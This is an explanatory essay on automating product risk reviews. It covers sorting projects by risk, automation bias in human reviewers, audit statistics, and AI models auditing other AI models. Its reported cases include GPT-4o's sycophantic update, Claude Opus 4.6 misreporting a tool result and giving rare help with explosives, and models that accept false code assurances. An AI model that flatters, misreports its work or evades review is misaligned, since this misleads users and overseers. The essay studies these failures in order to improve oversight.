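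One incident also can't show that automation has made launches more dangerous in general. Suppose Meta had six serious incidents in its last year of human review and ten in its first year of automated review, with the same number of launches each year. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a split at least that unfavourable to automation more than one time in five. The comparison would be even harder if Meta had launched more AI products in the second year, because those products might be riskier under either kind of review.

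## Can projects be sorted correctly into low and high risk?

A company that automates decisions on most projects and sends the rest to expert reviewers must first sort them by risk. The experts can only catch risks in projects they receive, so sorting mistakes limit what they can achieve. If the hypothetical messaging app's contact feature gets an automated decision, an expert who would have thought of the violent former partner won't review it.

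Sorting projects by risk is partly circular. A review is meant to determine how risky a project is, but the company has to estimate that risk beforehand to decide who should do the review. It therefore relies on things it can check easily, such as questionnaire answers or the type of data involved.

Sorting rules are imperfect because risk depends on use. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) treats an AI system's risk as arising from its use for a particular decision, not as a property of the system. The same is true of data. Live location sharing and the contact feature use the same location data, so a rule based only on data type would treat them alike, although the contact feature is far more dangerous.

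### Sorting code changes

The best figures on sorting come from software engineering, where companies try to predict which code changes will cause failures. At Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, engineers must write a report after an incident and link it to the change responsible. About 5% of changes lead to such an incident, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026). The researchers used incident reports to identify 149 risky changes, then trained a program to distinguish them from 2,831 safe ones.

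Meta already lets software approve some code changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that does this in stages. It first excludes certain code, such as code covered by financial reporting law. A statistical model then scores how likely the change is to cause an incident, and only changes below a set score continue. Finally, a language model reads the code and must rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher that every part of the change belongs to a list of safe types, such as removing unused code. If it detects any sign of risk, the change goes to a person.

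RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. Engineers reversed these changes a third as often as other changes, and the changes RADAR reviewed caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. Meta relaxed the limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues saw no decline in safety.

This is good evidence that a company can pick out a large group of safe code changes. It doesn't show that automated review made those changes safer, because RADAR selects changes that would probably have caused few incidents under human review too. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random, but they report that experts who examined the incidents did not think a human reviewer would have detected any of them.

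Adams and colleagues explain the risk score with a hypothetical example in which the model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Even sorting this good would leave the other 40% of incident-causing changes among the 90% that the model did not flag.

Product risks are harder to sort this way. When a code change breaks a service, engineers usually notice and can trace the cause, which gives the model another example to learn from. The contact feature could run for years without a fault while exposing people to former partners. Nobody would reverse it or file an incident report, so a model trained on those records would learn that features like it are safe.

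### When the questionnaire omits the relevant question

Sherman says that people handle whatever the automated review flags or doesn't cover, but that depends on whether the questionnaire includes questions about the danger. Suppose the messaging app's questionnaire covers what data a feature collects, how long the company keeps them and whether it shares them with other companies. The team could answer everything truthfully without mentioning that the feature reveals users to people they are avoiding.

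A company can omit a question about a risk it knows about. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had discussed this risk and were researching related problems, but no test in the launch process measured it. The existing tests had good results, so the company launched the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

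People were involved throughout, so this was not a failure of automated sorting. Still, the testers noticed something that no test covered. A questionnaire could include an open question about other concerns, but the product team could only report a problem it had noticed.

Teams can also misunderstand a question on the form. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff who used an online questionnaire to sort AI systems into the risk levels of the EU's AI Act. Legal experts had checked the questions, and the tool offered definitions and examples.

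Some participants still misclassified their systems because they considered possible misuse when the law concerned intended use. A safety reviewer would want them to consider misuse, so a form written for legal classification may not suit a safety review. The term "safety component" also caused problems because EU machinery law defines it differently from the AI Act. An engineer who knew the machinery definition could choose the wrong answer without noticing.

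Of the 67 participants who used the final version alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Schnitzer and colleagues don't report how many classifications were wrong, and people who unknowingly misread a question would not have reported difficulty with it. Only six of the 67 opened the contact details for an expert, although participants rated having an expert available very highly. Many may not have needed help, but a process in which product teams decide whether to ask for manual review, as Allyn and Bond describe at Meta, depends on people recognising when they need it.

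### When the team describes its project favourably

Product teams also have a reason to choose the answers that lead to a quick launch, as Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, pointed out. The more clearly a system explains its decisions, the easier it is to choose those answers. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes an earlier Meta system that blocked risky code changes during code freezes, when the company restricts changes. The system showed developers the risk score, the reasons for it and what they could do to lower it.

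Explaining a risk score is useful when the system reviews code, because a developer may lower the score by removing the danger, but with a questionnaire, a team can lower it by rewriting the description without changing the product. After a few attempts, the team will learn that "existing signals" gets through more easily than "precise location". The company could hide the reasons for its decisions, but then honest teams would not learn what to fix.

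A better defence is to take the facts from a source other than the team's description, such as the code. Protti says Meta's system checks code for gaps. But a team may propose a project before writing any code, and reviewers can't learn from the code that a user has left a violent partner.

The company can also let someone else sort the projects, and medical research has long done something similar. An ethics board gives risky studies a full review, lets a single reviewer approve many low-risk ones, and exempts some studies that use only existing health records. *Resident Research in Emergency Medicine* advises that the board, not the investigator, should decide whether a study is exempt.

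Practice varies, however. Agapito, Ng and colleagues used an "exempt self-determination process" at the University of California, Irvine, for *Neuropsychiatric complications and associated management in adolescent and young adult cancer survivors*. They had no direct contact with participants and worked with data from which the database's managers had removed identifying information. Self-sorting is easier to defend when the low-risk category depends on a few facts like these, which an outsider can check afterwards. A project description such as "Improves suggestions using existing signals" gives an outsider almost nothing to check.

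### How AI models treat reassuring statements

A language model could in principle question a favourable description. The closest test is *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026), a study of AI code auditors. Language models had to decide whether short pieces of code contained a security vulnerability. Each piece had a vulnerable and a repaired version.

The models also received notes like those that a code analysis tool produces. Some notes were true, but others falsely reported that a safety check was present or missing. For example, according to one false note, line 12 checked a value, but that line contained no check. The model had the code and could have found this out by reading the line.

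False assurances did more damage than false warnings. A DeepSeek chat model found 75% of the vulnerable pieces of code when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models, and false assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False warnings did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations, and they improved it in two, because a model that looked for the supposedly missing check often found it.

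The DeepSeek model disputed false warnings in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. It seems to have missed the false assurances mostly because it did not check them. When Liu and Gao had the model check each claim as a separate task, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false warnings.

Telling the model during the audit to treat assurances as unverified claims worked well at first, but the improvement largely disappeared on new code. Having the model check every claim in a separate step and then showing it which claims the code contradicted worked better. On new code, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved by half as much, which could have been chance.

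A company could apply the same idea to risk reviews. Before an AI reviewer assesses a project, a separate step could extract reassuring claims such as "no new data" or "adults only" and check them against the code and data records.

The experiment differs from a product review in several ways. Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves and presented them as the output of a tool, and a model might be less likely to accept notes from a product team. They tested only C and C++ code and models from four Chinese companies, mostly with extended reasoning switched off. Determining whether line 12 contains a check is also much simpler than determining whether a feature endangers people.

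Some of the differences suggest that product reviews would do worse. The models in the experiment could compare each assurance with the code, but a model that is given only a questionnaire has nothing to compare it with. A system of fixed rules doesn't check whether answers are true.

### When many small changes add up

Sorting can fail even if the questions are good and the answers honest, because a company usually sorts one change at a time. Suppose the messaging app's team builds the contact feature in four steps over a year:

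1. It stores positions for 14 days to make live sharing more reliable.
2. It compares phones' positions overnight to detect fake accounts.
3. It adds a "People you may know" list based on users' address books.
4. It improves that list with results from the overnight comparison.

Each step slightly extends something the company has already approved, so each might receive an automated decision. Together, the steps produce a feature that an expert would probably have stopped, but no expert receives a proposal for the whole feature.

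The GPT-4o update suggests that changes can cause harm together even if each is harmless alone. It combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". OpenAI did test the combined model, so reviewing changes together doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the problem.

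A company can't send every small change to an expert without giving up on automation. It could compare each proposal with the last version an expert examined rather than the previous one. It could also require an expert review whenever a team wants to use data for a new purpose, which would have caught the second step above. Monitoring after launch would help less, because in this example every protection works as intended.

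### When automation reduces missed risks

Sorting errors don't by themselves make automation worse than the old process, because experts miss risks too. Whether the company misses fewer serious risks overall depends on four numbers:

- **h0** is the share of seriously risky projects that experts caught when they reviewed everything.
- **s** is the share of seriously risky projects that sorting now sends to experts.
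- **h** is the share of those projects that the experts catch.
- **a** is the share that automated review catches among the seriously risky projects that sorting did not send to experts.

Experts now catch s × h of the seriously risky projects. Automated review catches (1 − s) × a. So the new process misses fewer risks than the old one only if:

s·h + (1 − s)·a > h0

The following numbers are invented. A company reviews 20,000 projects a year, of which 400 are seriously risky. When experts reviewed everything, they caught 320 of these (80%) and missed 80. The company now sends 2,000 projects to experts, including 280 of the 400 risky ones, so s = 0.7. The other 18,000 get an automated decision. They include 120 risky projects, and automated review catches 72 of these (60%) and misses 48.

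If the experts still catch 80% of the risky projects they see, they miss 56 of the 280, and total misses rise from 80 to 104. If they use their extra time well and catch 90%, they miss only 28, and the total falls to 76. Total misses stay at 80 if the experts catch about 89%.

| Invented scenario | s | h | a | Missed out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts review everything | 1 | 0.8 | – | 80 |
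| Automation, experts no better than before | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 104 |
| Automation, experts improve | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 76 |
| Experts improve, but automated review is weak on badly sorted projects | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 112 |
| Experts improve, but sorting is no better than chance | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 148 |

If the experts don't improve, the condition reduces to a > h0, so the automated review would have to be better than the experts. A company that automates with a weaker reviewer is therefore relying on its remaining experts to do better than before. In this example, the experts would have ten times as long per project, but only if the company kept them all.

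*a* is probably lower than a general test of the AI reviewer would suggest. Sorting misses many risky projects because their descriptions hide the danger, and the AI reviewer may then work from the same descriptions. If *a* falls to 0.3, the company would miss 84 projects even with perfect experts, which is still worse than before. Language models found only about a third of the documented risks in government privacy assessments, although a share of risks isn't the same as a share of risky projects.

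The formula leaves out the benefits of faster launches and earlier warnings, and it counts all serious risks equally. But it does show which four numbers a company has to measure, and Meta's published accounts include none of them. A company should measure its old catch rate before it stops reviewing everything, because that rate is hard to recover afterward.

### What a clean audit can prove

Meta has said it audits automated decisions. How much an audit sample reveals depends on its size, because serious misses are rare. In the invented example, automated review misses 48 risky projects among 18,000 decisions. Suppose auditors re-examine a random sample of 500. The sample will contain 1.3 of the 48 on average, and the chance that it contains none is:

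(1 − 500/18,000)^48 ≈ 0.26

So about one audit in four would find nothing wrong. The company might then truthfully report that 500 checks had found no serious errors.

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to interpret a result like this. *Missing data as data* explains that if an event does not occur in a sample of n cases, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. The upper limit is the rate p at which a sample of that size would have a 5% chance of containing no events. For rare events, that chance, (1 − p)^n, is close to e^(−pn), which equals 0.05 when pn is about 3.

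If auditors check a sample of 500 decisions and find no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 3/500, or 0.6%. Across 18,000 decisions, that is 108 missed projects, which is more than twice the true number and more than the 80 that experts missed when they reviewed everything. Such an audit therefore can't show whether automation has made the reviews better or worse. To rule out more than 48 misses, the auditors would need to find no misses in a sample of 1,125.

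Drug researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that how to interpret a zero also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the auditors recognise only 80% of the misses they examine, the chance of finding none rises from 26% to 34%, and the upper limit rises from 108 to 135.

A clean overall result can also hide a problem in one category. The rule of three applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Suppose 1,800 of the automated projects affect children, and the sample includes 50 of them, with no misses. The upper limit on that group's miss rate is 3/50, or 6%, which is again 108 projects. The audit can't rule out that children's products account for nearly all the misses.

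### Better ways to find the misses

The auditors could use targeted sampling, which concentrates on projects that are more likely to be dangerous. Suppose 2,000 of the 18,000 automated projects involve location data, children or contact between strangers, and these contain 30 of the 48 misses. If the auditors examine 400 of these projects, their sample will include six misses on average, and the chance that it includes none is about one in 800. But if they use their other 100 checks on the remaining 16,000 projects and find nothing, that group could still contain as many as 480 misses. A company therefore needs a random sample as well, and it should calculate the results for each group separately.

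Targeting also fails if the auditors select projects using the questionnaire answers that led to the sorting errors. They should use independent information, such as records of what data each feature reads. Those records would include the contact feature even if its team never used the word "location".

The company could estimate *s* without waiting for real failures by submitting test proposals with known risks and counting how many reach an expert. If 70 of 100 do, the estimate is 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.60 to 0.78. The company could also estimate *a* from the test proposals that take the automated route.

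The test proposals have to resemble what a product team would write. Adapting Liu and Gao's method, a company could describe the same project twice and change only the reassuring statements. If the candid version goes to an expert and the flattering one gets an automated decision, the company has measured how far wording affects its sorting.

Old projects that experts rejected would be an easy source of test cases, provided the AI reviewer can't look up the earlier decision. Somebody must already know about a risk to plant a test case for it, so planted cases won't reveal a kind of harm that nobody at the company has considered.

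**Double review.** An expert and the automated system could also review the same projects without seeing each other's results. Suppose they review 1,000 randomly chosen projects. The expert finds 15 seriously risky ones, and the system finds 12, including nine (60%) of the expert's 15. If the system is equally good at finding the risky projects the expert missed, its 12 are 60% of the total, so the total is 20. Together they found 18, so there are probably about two that neither found.

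This estimate is too optimistic if the expert and the system tend to miss the same projects. If neither considers violent former partners, their lists will match and the company will underestimate how many projects it has missed. It could reduce this problem by choosing an expert from a different field, such as someone who has worked with victims of domestic abuse.

The timing of the second review matters too. RADAR lets engineers put some code changes into use before a person reviews them. That works for code because engineers can usually reverse a bad change, but the messaging app can't take back a suggestion that a former partner has already seen.

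## Do the remaining human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

When a company automates most reviews, its remaining experts must catch a larger share of the risky projects they receive, or the total number missed may rise. These experts often start from the AI reviewer's output, such as a list of risks, so their success depends partly on how they respond when that output is wrong.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) defines two errors that psychologists distinguish. A person makes a commission error by adopting a wrong output, and an omission error by overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. If the AI reviewer reports that the hypothetical messaging app deletes positions after 14 days, but the server keeps them for 90, an expert who accepts the report makes a commission error. If the AI reviewer's list leaves out the violent former partner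 and the expert doesn't add him, she makes an omission error.

Omission errors matter more than commission errors in a risk review. The expert can check a wrong statement against the code, but she has to think of a missing risk herself, while looking at a list that seems complete. Most experiments nevertheless measure commission errors, probably because researchers can easily plant a wrong answer and count how many people accept it.

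### Accepting a wrong answer

Some of the largest effects come from breast cancer screening. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings from a supposed AI system, and the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarizes the results: when the advice was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

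These drops overstate the harm from wrong advice, because the higher figures include the benefit of correct advice. If an inexperienced radiologist would get 60% right alone, correct advice adds about 20 percentage points and wrong advice removes about 40. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know how accurate people are without advice.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) measured how well clinicians catch an AI's mistakes. In the study, 259 clinicians reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease (COPD), or any combination of them. Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. For conditions where the AI's prediction was nearly always wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the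 time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its prediction.

Rosbach and colleagues found a smaller effect among 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task with AI predictions at least two weeks later. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned a previously correct estimate at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Those with more professional experience relied less on the AI.

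People without expertise can catch obvious errors but often miss those that take knowledge of the rules to spot. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Participants caught 82% of the typing errors and about 77% of the figures that belonged to a different year or category. When they had to apply the reporting rules to find the error, they caught only 31%.

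Everyone in that experiment saw suggestions, so the 31% may reflect the difficulty of the task more than misplaced trust in AI. A company that lets product teams check an AI reviewer's output would have the problem either way. An engineer would probably notice if the AI reviewer wrote "9 days" instead of "90 days", but might not if it wrongly concluded that guesses about who knows whom are not personal data.

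### Overlooking what the system left out

Jabbour and colleagues also come closest to testing omission errors. Slightly more than half of their clinicians used a version of the AI that hid the predictions likely to mislead them. For each hidden prediction, the screen showed a message that the model "defers to you". Before starting, these clinicians had to confirm that this message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

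| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated a condition the patient did not have | Failed to treat a condition the patient had |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Mostly wrong AI predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Those predictions hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its normal level, but clinicians still missed 11 more conditions in every 100 than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the AI showed no prediction for a condition, some clinicians took this as a sign that the condition was absent. The conditions the AI did show may also have come to mind more easily.

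Both explanations could apply to a list of product risks, and a product reviewer would have less help than these clinicians. The clinicians knew which three conditions to consider and saw an explicit notice that the AI was offering no opinion on one of them. A product reviewer gets no such notice when an AI reviewer's list omits a risk, such as a violent former partner.

Tiredness may explain part of the increase in missed conditions, because the clinicians always treated the cases without AI first, but it would not easily explain why unnecessary treatment returned to normal. Missed conditions increased by only two percentage points among clinicians who had used decision support software before, compared with 13 among the others. This suggests experience may help, but the study was too small to test the difference, and the experienced group also included more physicians.

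Older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for radiologists also raises the possibility that a list harms the best reviewers most. In an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues, cited by Roy and colleagues, the software helped the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue find 1.6 more of every 100 cancers, while the six best readers found 14.5 fewer with it. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but a company that reported only the average effect of its AI reviewer could overlook such a pattern.

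### Experts doing their own work

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) counted nine experiments on AI assistance that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did real tasks from their own work.

This makes sense, because an expert who can read the raw data doesn't need the AI's answer. But a count of studies is weak evidence about the size of an effect, since a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. The radiologists and pathologists also made these errors despite their relevant expertise, although they were working in experiments and not with their own patients.

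Whether company reviewers resemble the experts in the favourable studies depends on their job. An expert who reads a flagged project's design documents herself and has a day to think is like them, because she is doing her own work in her own field. If she has to confirm the AI reviewer's output on 40 projects a day, she is more like the pathologists under time pressure. Members of a product team know their product well but usually lack privacy expertise, so on questions of harm they are more like Beck's online workers.

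Even in the best of these conditions, an expert product reviewer is at a disadvantage compared with a radiologist, who sees the image itself. The reviewer may see only a description written by people who want to launch the product.

### When each reviewer has twice as much work

The best recent evidence on workload comes from software engineering. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

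Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Because more people were also writing code, the company's total volume grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

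Because volume tripled, the percentages hide part of the change. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 at the end:

| Type of review | Before, out of 100 | After, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Automated review | 19 | 260 |

Reviewers commented on more code in total, but the amount that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that people can carefully review only a limited amount of code, and that they mostly approve extra work quickly.

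The pattern may not be limited to a company with a target. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, reports that most AI-assisted pull requests were closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little responsibility for the code were approved faster than those from core members.

He and colleagues found no sign that the company's code suddenly became worse. The revert rate, which is the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. These findings support the case for automation, because the company replaced much of its human review without an obvious increase in faults that engineers notice quickly.

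However, the revert rate measures review quality poorly. Engineers revert a change only if somebody notices a problem and decides that reverting is the best fix. They may instead repair a serious defect with new code months later, or never find it. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The revert rate can also fall while the number of failures rises. He et al. estimate that reverts per developer grew 1.4 times while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times.

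The revert rate barely reflects privacy and safety risks. If overworked reviewers approved ten features like the contact feature without comment, the rate would not change, because all ten would work as intended.

### Does human oversight make a flawed system look safe?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues that a rule requiring human oversight can do harm even if everyone follows it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that assign people to check algorithmic decisions. He writes that the evidence suggests people can't do this reliably, yet the promise of oversight makes governments and the public more comfortable with a faulty algorithm. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

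Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification.

Green's argument applies to Protti's assurance that experts at Meta double-check the AI's first pass. The assurance may be true, but without a figure for how many mistakes the experts catch, outsiders can't tell whether the check protects anyone. If Meta cited the check as a reason to trust the system, it would be asking people to rely on the experts' ability to catch the AI's mistakes, which Green doubts. Companies don't need public approval to adopt internal software, so the public approval part of Green's proposal would be harder to apply to them.

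People may catch many errors even under poor conditions. The clinicians in Jabbour's study still made the right decision half the time when the AI was mostly wrong. A company that removed its reviewers would miss the errors they catch, so imperfect oversight can be better than none. Green objects to treating reviewers' presence as sufficient protection, but he does not propose removing them without putting something in their place.

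Defenders of oversight can also reply that the experiments show badly designed reviews failing, and that better designs might succeed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) takes a similar view. It says that approving AI-written output without understanding it is "meaningless", which is close to Green's position, but it proposes testing whether people understand what they approve.

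Green's argument therefore works well against a policy that merely requires a person to sign off, but less well against one that requires the company to measure what that person catches and to stop using the system if the result is poor. Green himself proposes something similar, that agencies provide evidence for their oversight.

### What a company loses besides detection

An expert may be worth keeping even if she finds no more risks than the software, because she can delay a launch. If the expert reviewing the contact feature says she needs a week to speak to a women's shelter, the team has to wait. A company could give an AI reviewer the same power, but one that automates to launch faster may not want to.

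Dissent is harder to automate. An expert who thinks a risk is serious can tell her manager, refuse to sign, or go to a regulator. The company can ignore her, as OpenAI ignored testers' doubts when it launched the GPT-4o update, but somebody then knows that she objected. A language model can write an equally good objection, but it will not repeat that objection at the next meeting unless someone builds a process for that. Having fewer reviewers also means fewer people who might object together.

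Experienced reviewers remember past failures, including projects that the company cancelled before anyone wrote a proper report. A reviewer might recall that an earlier contact feature exposed patients at a clinic, even if the new proposal doesn't mention clinics. Written records remain when people leave, but someone must record failures as well as approvals. Staff cuts such as Meta's may remove the people who know what the records leave out.

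Automation also removes the cases that new experts learn from. If 20 reviewers share 1,800 projects a month, each sees more than 1,000 a year. If software handles 90% of the projects and the company keeps all 20 reviewers, each sees about 108 a year. Those are the hardest projects, and a newcomer may not yet know what an ordinary one looks like.

Some experimental evidence suggests that relying on AI slows learning. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood less and were worse at reading code and finding faults, and they were not significantly faster on average. Risk reviewers might learn differently. A company could also train them on old projects whose outcomes it knows, but it would have to pay for that training, whereas under the old process reviewers learned while doing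 necessary work.

### Designing a better human review

An obvious remedy is to have the expert write down her own risks before she sees the AI reviewer's list. She then can't overlook the violent former partner because the list omitted him. But seeing the list afterwards can still change her mind. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

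A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, but general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI moved about 54%. Suppose an expert rates the contact feature's risk at 8 out of 10 and the AI reviewer then rates it at 2. With a weight of 0.54, her final rating would be 8 − 0.54 × 6 ≈ 4.8. If the company sends only projects rated 5 or higher to a senior expert, this project would no longer be sent because of the AI's rating.

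The company should therefore keep her first judgement and require a written reason for removing any risk from it. This protects against omission errors caused by the list, but an expert who does a full review before opening the list saves little time. The company could use this method only for its most serious projects and a random sample of the others.

Showing arguments on both sides might take less time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions and help from GPT-4, which answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but not more accurate overall.

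For a risk review, that tradeoff might still be worthwhile, because missing a real danger usually does more harm than examining a false one. An AI reviewer could argue that the contact feature is safe and then that it is dangerous. One limit of this method is that participants chose between two answers they could see, while an expert reviewer may need to think of a risk that neither argument mentions.

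Letting people investigate for themselves does not reliably help them catch mistakes either. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched GPT-4's longer answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A group that also had a research guide from GPT-4 did no better overall. An expert might do better with information from outside the system, such as a conversation with someone who has worked with stalking victims.

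In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants who had to enter the right figure after marking a suggestion wrong marked fewer suggestions wrong and missed more errors. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, 68% compared with 66%, because they also raised fewer false alarms. A risk review form that requires a page of reasons for an objection but only one click for an approval would probably discourage objections too. The company could ask for a short reason in both cases.

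A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. That trade-off may be acceptable in a risk review, so a company could include some sceptics among its reviewers. The study measured attitudes but did not change them, so it does not show that making a person more sceptical would improve her work.

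Bodkin and colleagues propose a stronger measure for AI laboratories. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible, who would have to answer without using AI. If nobody could explain an important part, releases that depend on the work would stop until somebody could. If this measure were applied to risk reviews, an auditor might ask the expert who approved the contact feature what happens when two people meet only because a court has ordered it.

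They expect people to read more carefully if they know they may have to explain their decisions, and cite experiments in which accountability reduced automation bias. If a quarter of all approvals would fail such an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 0.99). If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. Nobody has yet tested the full proposal, and an expert who can explain a project perfectly may still have overlooked the violent former partner.

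A company could measure how that kind of omission affects reviewers. It could take 200 old projects, each with one serious risk that experts identified at the time, and give them to reviewers who have never seen them. For 100 projects, the reviewers would get an AI-written list with the serious risk deleted. For the other 100, they would get no list. If they found the risk in 70 projects without a list and in 55 with one, the list would have lowered the detection rate by 15 percentage points. With samples of this size, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points, so the company would need several hundred more projects to get a precise estimate.

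## Can an AI model independently review another AI model?

If overworked experts miss many of an AI reviewer's mistakes, a company could have a second AI system check the first. AI laboratories already use AI to check their own models. Before releasing a model, they use other models to hold test conversations with it, grade its answers, summarise the results and suggest what to test next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says models can now behave in far more ways than researchers could test by hand.

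A reviewer can be independent because it has no stake in the result, or because it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. An AI model has no financial stake in a launch, but the company that wants to launch chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides what to do about its findings. Two models trained on much the same text may also overlook the same dangers.

### From a suspicion to a published finding

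Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes one such audit in detail. The audit checks for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against what the developer or users want, such as deceiving a user or sabotaging work.

The process starts with researchers, who spent many working days thinking of situations in which a model might behave badly and turned them into about 770 short instructions. For example, an instruction might be to check whether the model misleads users about work it has done.

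Another model, the auditor, then carries out each instruction. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used as the auditor a version of the older Claude Opus 4.5 that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The auditor writes the background instructions for the model under test, plays the user, and invents tools and the results they return. It can also rewind a conversation and try a different approach. A filter built on a language model checks for needlessly unrealistic details.

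Next, a model grades each transcript on more than twenty measures, including deception, flattery and intent to sabotage. Anthropic ran each instruction three times, for about 2,400 investigations in all, and averaged the grades. An average can hide a serious problem. Anthropic notes that a model that gives detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time might score about the same as one that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party.

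People also read transcripts that the grader had scored highly for misuse. They found rare cases in which Opus 4.6 gave significant help with making explosives or illegal drugs.

A bad grade needs further investigation because a grader that reads only the transcript can't always tell whether a false statement was meant to deceive. The audit found that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported tool results. In one test, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem. The model gave the user the correct answer, 491, but claimed that the tool had produced it. Researchers first found patterns associated with deception in the model's internal activity. When they traced the calculation further, they found that the model had already worked out 491 itself and drawn on that result when it replied. They concluded that it had probably not intended to deceive anyone.

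The formal sign-off comes later. Specialist teams summarise the tests of dangerous capabilities in a report, and an internal team called Alignment Stress Testing criticises it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then decide which level of safeguards the model needs. So people make the final decision, but much of their evidence has passed through several models. If the auditor never creates a dangerous situation, or the grader rates a bad transcript as harmless, probably nobody will read about the problem.

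Anthropic also says that an audit of this size is certain to miss some very rare failures. By the rule of three, a behaviour that appeared in none of 2,400 independent investigations could still occur in up to one in 800 similar conversations, or 1,250 in a million.

### Tests with planted problems

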